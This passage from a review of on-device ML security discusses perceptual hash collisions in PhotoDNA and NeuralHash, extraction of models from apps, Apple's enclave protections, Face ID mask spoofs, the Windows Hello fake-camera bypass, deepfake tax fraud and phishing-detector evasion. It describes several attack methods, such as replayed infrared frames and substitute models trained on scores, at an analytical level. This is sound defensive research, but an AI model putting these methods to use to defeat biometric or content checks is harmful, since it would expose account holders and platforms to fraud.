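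The 202,599 photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions amount to roughly 1 in 1.7 billion pairs. At that rate, a hypothetical list of 100,000 similar portraits would match about 1 in 17,000 innocent portraits. That is nearly 60 times the rate Apple assumed when it set the threshold at 30. The rate should be lower for a real list and a real photo library, because their images would be more varied.

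### PhotoDNA after the leaks

PhotoDNA has no trained weights, but it shows the risk of sharing a secret function with many licensees. Several leaks have given outsiders working copies of the software. The exact calculation was still not public when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel submitted their paper, so they ran the leaked software without knowing its steps. In 2026, VietnamPlus reported that KU Leuven researchers had reconstructed how PhotoDNA works. That report may refer to further research, or it may overstate this study.

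Microsoft hasn't disclosed how close two PhotoDNA hashes must be to count as a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used the same celebrity photos to test two settings that earlier researchers had recommended. At the stricter setting, PhotoDNA made one false match and missed 24% of near-duplicate pictures. At the looser one, it made 32 false matches and missed 18%. Earlier studies had reported no false matches and fewer than 1% missed. Microsoft is discussing the findings with the researchers, who say the results apply to the version now in use.

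The official figure is hard to compare with these. The European Commission reported in 2023 that PhotoDNA makes at most 1 false match in 50 billion. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, this number comes from a 2019 report by Farid, who helped design PhotoDNA, and the report doesn't explain how he obtained it. If it refers to single comparisons, the stricter setting did about as well, since one false match in 20.5 billion pairs is too few to tell the two rates apart. The looser setting's rate, about 1 in 640 million, was nearly 80 times the official figure.

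The missed duplicates should also be interpreted with caution, because the researchers counted separate shots of a person in almost the same pose as near-duplicates, along with true copies. A system for finding copies of known images arguably doesn't have to match separate shots.

Even with these reservations, the study weakens the case for keeping PhotoDNA's method secret. The researchers needed only working software, which any licensee or anyone with a leaked copy has. Secrecy also made independent testing difficult for more than a decade, while governments repeated an accuracy figure that no outsider could check.

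Secrecy may also have led people to trust the hashes too much. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite work in which neural networks partly recreated images from their PhotoDNA hashes, although Microsoft says this can't be done. Struppek and colleagues found a milder leak in NeuralHash. From the hash alone, a simple classifier picked the right category out of 1,000 for 4.3% of photos, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Organisations that share hash lists should therefore treat them as sensitive, whether or not the hash function is public.

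### Models inside ordinary apps

Most models on phones have less protection than Face ID's. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) searched 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models. The researchers used fairly simple techniques to recover models from 66% of the apps that had encryption or another protection. If that rate held for every protected app, models could be recovered from about 80% of the 1,468 apps (41% + 0.66 × 59%). Many of the recovered models recognised faces or checked that a face was live.

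Encryption cannot fully protect a model on a phone, because the phone must decrypt the model to run it. An app that carries the key in its code gives an attacker both the encrypted model and the key to decrypt it. Even if the key is well hidden, the decrypted weights may appear in memory while the app is running.

Apple now offers app developers a stronger method. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple's developer tools encrypt a model and send the key to Apple's servers. When a user first opens the app, it downloads the key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and decryption, and Apple has made FairPlay's code very hard to follow. Pastuszak worked out the file format and the type of encryption but couldn't get the key.

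He then got around the problem by attaching a debugging tool to the running app, which let him feed the model his own inputs and read its predictions. Apple's system had kept the weights secret, but it did not stop him from using the model.

That may be enough for an attacker who wants to fool the model. The attacker has to use queries instead of a white-box attack, but can make unlimited attempts with nobody watching for similar queries. The attacker can also read the model's output directly, including any scores that the app never shows its user. Score-based attacks in the laboratory needed roughly 10,000 queries, which a phone could answer quickly if each takes a fraction of a second. Encryption of this kind still helps against someone who wants to extract every weight, so it protects a developer's investment in a model better than it protects a security check that depends on the model.

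### What an enclave adds

An enclave closes some of these gaps by decrypting and running the model where ordinary software can't reach it. An attacker using a debugging tool on the main processor can't read the weights or feed in chosen pictures. On an iPhone, the enclave's input must also be signed captures from the phone's own camera, so an attacker can't privately test images on Face ID as easily as Pastuszak did with an app.

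Bryngelson's study describes how Apple separates programs that share the ordinary Neural Engine. Before a secure program takes over, the engine finishes its other work and switches off and on again, so neither side can read data the other left behind. On the M5, models also run inside an additional isolated component that can use only the memory assigned to it.

Bryngelson found one leak between programs, on the M1. When one program uses the engine, another waits longer for its turn. By timing its own requests, the second program can tell that the first is running and roughly how busy it is. The leak carries 20 to 50 bits a second and reveals no weights or inputs. In a separate test, three programs running at once checked their results 9,000 times and found no trace of one another's data.

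These protections depend on the enclave's own secrets not leaking. The enclave's isolation may have worked as intended on the iPhone XR, but the protections still failed. The weights were in a file outside the enclave, and the leaked firmware key led to the key for that file. Apple could have avoided this by encrypting each phone's copy of the weights with a key unique to its chip. A copied file would then be useless elsewhere, though someone who broke into one phone's enclave could still read the weights there.

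Physical attacks are another risk. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The same data written to the same place in memory always produced the same encrypted result, so the researchers could recover secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by watching for repeats.

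That result doesn't apply directly to iPhones, which have a different enclave and stack their memory on top of the processor. But it shows that it's dangerous to assume an attacker can't touch the hardware. A cloud company can lock its server room, but an attacker who wants a phone's model can buy the phone and take as long as they like. A method too slow or expensive for opening one stolen phone may still be worth using once to get a model that millions of phones share.

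## Incidents and surveys of practice

An attacker who took apart an iPhone's enclave would get a model that millions of phones share, but the attacks reported outside the laboratory have used simpler methods. Attackers made masks, replaced the camera or fed in animated photos of someone else. The published accounts contain no sign that they had the model's weights.

### Two masks and a withdrawn talk

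In November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav posted a video of a mask unlocking the phone. The mask had a plastic frame, a silicone nose and paper eyes. Bkav (2017) put its cost at about $150.

A Reuters reporter then watched the mask work several times, according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017). But a Bkav vice president declined to enrol his face again and repeat the test. He said the phone and mask had to be at very specific angles, and that refining the mask could take up to nine hours.

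His refusal matters because Face ID learns from near misses followed by the correct passcode, so someone who repeatedly tested a mask and then entered the passcode might teach the phone to accept it. Bkav said it had used no passcode while making the mask. It also argued that a phone that had learned the mask would have accepted it from other angles, which this phone didn't do. The second argument is weak because a phone that had learned the mask from one angle might accept it only at that angle.

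Bkav also didn't explain how it could test for so long without entering a passcode, which the phone requires after five failures. It replied that its work was a proof of concept and that the limit would matter only in a real attack. It said it had prepared for two months before fooling a Samsung iris scanner on the first try. An attacker with a practice phone would prepare in the same way.

Later that month, Bkav released a video of a second mask, made of stone powder with printed infrared images of the eyes. Bkav said it enrolled the owner's face, then immediately held up the mask, and the phone unlocked. If so, the phone had no time to adapt to the mask. But the only evidence is Bkav's own video, and Bkav made smartphones that competed with Apple's.

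Wish Wu, who later traced the Face ID weight file, was due to tell the Black Hat Asia conference in March 2019 that a picture printed on an ordinary black-and-white printer and some tape could defeat Face ID. According to CGTN's *Cyber researcher pulls public talk on hacking Apple's Face ID* (2019), his employer, Ant Financial, asked him to withdraw the talk because the research was incomplete and would be misleading. Wu agreed. He said he could reproduce the result only on the iPhone X, under certain conditions, and not on the iPhone XS or XS Max.

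Ant's payment system worked with Face ID, so the company had a commercial reason to avoid the talk. Wu's own account of the limits suggests that the technical reason was also real.

| Attempt | Claim | Demonstration | Independent replication by January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bkav's first mask | It unlocks an iPhone X | Reuters saw it work, but without a new enrolment | None reported |
| Bkav's second mask | It unlocks an iPhone X straight after enrolment | Bkav's own video | None reported |
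| Wu's printed picture | It unlocks an iPhone X under certain conditions | Conference reviewers accepted his materials, but he withdrew the talk | None reported |

A Forbes reporter fooled several Android phones with a 3D-printed head but couldn't fool Face ID, according to Biometric Update's *Black Hat presentation on spoofing Face ID cancelled over incomplete research*. The test used only one head, so it doesn't show that Face ID would reject every mask.

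If any of the three spoofs worked, the sensor and the anti-spoofing network failed first, because they accepted a physical fake as a live face. Bkav said it got its idea from Apple's remark that Apple had trained the network on masks made by Hollywood professionals. Bkav reasoned that a network trained to recognise completely real and completely fake faces might accept a mixture of the two. This explanation is unproven, but it relies on public information about the training, not on the weights. With the weights, Bkav might have replaced some of its trial and error with calculation, so hiding them may have slowed the work.

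### A fake camera for Windows Hello

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for logging in to a computer with a face, fingerprint or PIN. In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk got past its face recognition with a USB device that imitated a camera. The device sent the computer infrared pictures of the owner that Tsarfati had captured earlier (*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, 2021).

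Cameras for Windows Hello take colour and infrared pictures, but the system used only the infrared ones to recognise the user. Tsarfati sent colour frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants and was still able to log in, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). Windows Central's *Researchers bypassed Windows Hello, but you probably don't have to worry* reports that he needed only one infrared picture of the owner and one other frame.

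The matching model correctly recognised the owner from a genuine picture. The failure was in the channel between camera and computer, where Windows accepted pictures from a device that falsely identified itself as a suitable camera. Neither secret weights nor a model that resists adversarial examples would have prevented this. Face ID's signed captures defend against this kind of substitution.

The attack wasn't easy to use on a stranger. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) notes that the attacker needed the victim's computer, the custom device and infrared pictures of the victim. Tsarfati said an attacker could get such a picture relatively easily (Threatpost, 2021), but he gave little detail on how (Infosecurity Magazine), and he demonstrated the attack with a picture of himself. CyberArk, which sells security products, and Microsoft, which had customers to reassure,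 both had an interest in how serious the flaw seemed.

Microsoft released a fix in July 2021, four months after CyberArk reported the problem. Threatpost reported in August that the bypass still worked in some situations. CyberArk had no evidence that criminals had used the bypass. It warned that other systems which accept plug-in cameras might have the same weakness, but it hadn't tested any.

Tsarfati (2021), in *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure*, lists three ideas for later work: turning a colour photo into an infrared one, manipulating the database of stored biometric data, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed data to find flaws. Converting colour photos would make the camera attack much more practical, because colour photos of most people are easy to find. Manipulating the database, which is the template store, could let an attacker replace the owner's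 template with their own and log in with their own face. The model would again be working correctly, so protecting templates from changes is as important as keeping them private.

### Fraud with animated photos

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes two fraudsters in China who exploited a face check in the tax system in 2018. They used a deepfake app to animate high-definition photos of other people. A modified phone then passed the results directly to the face recognition and liveness checks, without using its camera. Their shell company used these identities to issue fake tax invoices.

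Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the proceeds at $77 million, based on a newspaper report. They describe the scheme slightly differently, as billing the government under stolen identities. Both accounts are second-hand, but in both the fraudsters used other people's photos and got past a check for a live person.

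The channel failed by accepting data that hadn't come from the camera, and the liveness check failed by classifying an animated photo as a live person. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since it received a picture of the person whose identity the fraudsters were using. The app also appears to have allowed unlimited attempts, so the fraudsters could keep trying until one succeeded.

Raff and colleagues suggest replacing or supplementing the face check, for example by having people register in person and giving them a cryptographic key. This would have helped even if the fraudsters had known everything about the model, whereas hiding the weights did not stop them from supplying the correct face through an unintended channel.

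A company can also lose a secret model through an ordinary security mistake. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police and government agencies, left private source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server that anyone could reach. Researchers from the company SpiderSilk found them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that a thief could have used this information to obtain the model and prepare attacks on a private copy. The accounts report no such attack.

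### How people avoid content filters

Evasion of content matching has long relied on simple edits, from misspelled song names on Napster to small changes of pitch.

More detailed evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors look for copied logos and page layouts, much as a content matcher looks for copied films. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of one commercial detector whose model was hidden from phishers.

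In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated, or might have imitated, the 40 most commonly targeted websites. It marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then tried to work out what had confused the detector.

The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages stretched the logo, used a different one or left it out. The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably used easy methods they knew from experience rather than calculating gradients, but say they can't be certain because it is extremely difficult to prove how someone altered a picture.

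The selection of pages makes the conclusion even less certain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" verdict, so it would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and adversarial examples can contain changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple edits are common and sometimes work, but it could have missed the most successful calculated attacks.

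People can abuse a content matching system without fooling the matcher. Someone who registers a video they don't own can make claims on other people's copies, which the system matches correctly. An uploader can also dispute a valid claim and hope that the rights holder doesn't respond. YouTube's count of disputes doesn't separate such abuse from honest disagreements. Secret weights can't prevent this abuse, because it exploits the rules about ownership.

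### Hidden layers around a model

Facebook's spam filter hides much more than a model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers:

- The first looks for automated activity, such as scripts that make many requests in a short time.
- The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as posting unusually fast.
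- The fourth examines the content itself. This is where Facebook uses the kind of image classifier that most research papers attack.

Someone whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait and do nothing. It may respond differently to two identical posts. This disrupts query attacks, in which the attacker needs many responses and assumes that a change in the response comes from a change in the picture.

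Secrecy of this kind does fairly well on Carlini and colleagues' two tests. Facebook can change a rule about posting speed without retraining a model, and the answers an uploader gets reveal little about any one rule. But the description of the system comes partly from the company that built it and includes no figures for how much spam gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues also note that complexity alone isn't protection, because simple tricks still get past commercial phishing detectors made of many parts.

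### Whether attackers need the weights

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which rarely involves calculating gradients. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who sees no reason to prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. He thinks a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

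They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which a search for "evasion" returned two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search can miss relevant reports, and the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and made public.

In a 2021 contest, participants without access to the model weights had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a score between 0 and 1 for each page, and a score below 0.1 counted as success. Over 42 days, four teams achieved all 70 possible evasions.

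The number of queries ranged from 320 for the winning team to 9,982 for the team in fourth place. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, first planned to copy the detectors by querying them. The contest broke ties in favour of the team with fewer queries, so they dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Instead, they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work, and finished on the last day. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

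Apruzzese and colleagues take this as a warning against measuring the effort behind an attack only in queries. The winning attack used the fewest queries but required more expert time than the one in third place. Attackers evaded all seven detectors even though the weights were hidden. However, the contest favoured the attackers, since they could see scores and nobody closed their accounts.

Security researchers have used substitute models against commercial products too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a test of Proofpoint's email filter, which attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. The testers sent many emails, trained a substitute on the scores and used it to design messages that the filter missed. In another test, Kaspersky's researchers trained a substitute for their company's malware detector using only its yes-or-no answers. In both cases, the testers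 could query the system freely, which may have helped them more than anything they knew about its weights.

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* could be true for two reasons. Attackers may not need gradients because simple tricks work, or they may be unable to compute them because companies keep the weights secret, in which case secrecy is working as a defence. The phishing study can't show which reason is right, because the detector's model was hidden throughout.

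Cases in which outsiders got hold of the software are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. People produced collisions within hours or days of extracting NeuralHash, and researchers soon used gradients to produce thousands more. The antivirus product Cylance also ran on customers' computers, where researchers could take it apart. According to Raff and colleagues, these researchers found a list of approved software inside it and copied text associated with that list into malicious files, which the product then accepted. Having the software made this attack possible, but the attack didn't require gradients.

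Apruzzese and colleagues warn that open systems are increasingly dangerous because attackers can target them at several levels, including the source code, and they don't argue for publishing models. They also support research on defences against attackers with limited knowledge, even though critics say such defences violate Kerckhoffs's principle. Their argument is mainly about priorities, and it leaves room for secrecy as one of several ways to make an attack not worth carrying out.

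### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to train models to resist adversarial examples. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs. They weigh these extra errors against the attacks the model would prevent.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, and a fraction p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed. A robust model loses accuracy z but treats attacks like any other input. If an ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ, their equation for the expected costs gives a break-even point at

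z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a company should accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 to 17 points in the PubDef experiments, so it would not be worthwhile here.

How much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends heavily on how much harm an attack does. With a face login, letting in a thief who empties an account is far worse than making the owner type a passcode. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and only 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.6 points. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even rare attacks can justify a large loss of accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model could be worthwhile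 when some errors do more harm than others.

They recommend cheaper measures first. A company can require a credit card or cryptographic key to query its model, add handwritten rules, check a random sample of the model's decisions and retrain the model regularly so that attacks go out of date. They cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. Their argument therefore relies on secrecy more than the title suggests, since they consider white-box attacks impractical partly because most attackers can't get the model.

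Raff and colleagues find robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen data from the company, or when the model runs on customers' devices and a motivated attacker can recover it from the software. NeuralHash and many face recognition apps fall into the second case. Raff and colleagues also advise banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models to plan for robustness, because attackers have more to gain from them.

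The weakest part of the analysis is its estimate of how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues inferred the probabilities from scenarios and their own judgement, and they drew most of their eight case studies from a public list. In the 2025 version, they add that their ratings apply to an average company, not to every use. Raff had by then moved to the security company CrowdStrike, so he had practical experience of such attacks but also worked in an industry that sells protection around models.

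### What practitioners report

Surveys suggest that many companies wouldn't know how to assess these risks. In a 2020 survey, one of several summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most participants didn't know how to respond, and they worried most about someone tampering with training data. Raff and colleagues add that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

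Six out of 28 is 21%, but even if the companies had been chosen at random, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%. Companies that agree to discuss security with researchers may also be more interested in it than others.

Later studies found similar attitudes. Many developers told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022 and found that most did not understand enough to secure their systems, although a third felt insecure about attacks. Grosse and colleagues surveyed a larger group the same year (hundreds of practitioners, according to Apruzzese and colleagues) and found that most saw little reason to adopt defences.

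These studies are better evidence of how aware people are of attacks than of how dangerous the attacks are. Someone who has never thought about an attack is unlikely to be looking for one, so their answer that it isn't a problem is weak evidence. The surveys also date from 2020 to 2022 and may no longer describe current practice. Forecasts from the period instead overstated the danger. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022, and nothing in the evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues collected comes close to that.

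### Attacks that nobody reports

The lack of known attacks may also be a result of silence. A company might not notice a successful attack, might not recognise how the attacker did it, or might notice and decide not to tell anyone. Publicity could embarrass the company, help other attackers and alarm customers. If N attacks succeed, the public should expect to hear of about

N × d × r

where d is the share that companies detect and r is the share of those that they disclose. If both were 10%, eight public reports would stand for 800 attacks. Nobody knows the real values, so the same eight reports could also mean that such attacks are rare.

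Apruzzese and colleagues partly support this objection. They concede that only the attacker could say for certain whether a phishing page came from a gradient calculation. They add that outsiders can't inspect most commercial systems, and that only 20% of the 88 research papers they reviewed had tested a real one. They ask companies to share outlines of their systems and to pay researchers who report flaws, which would increase both d and r.

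Some attacks are more likely than others to go unreported. When a false match lets a thief into a bank account, the victim has a reason to complain, and the Chinese tax fraud became public after the money had gone. A pirated film that Content ID misses looks like any other upload to YouTube, and the rights holder may never find it. The shortage of reports is therefore better evidence that calculated attacks on face logins are rare than that calculated evasion of content matchers is rare.
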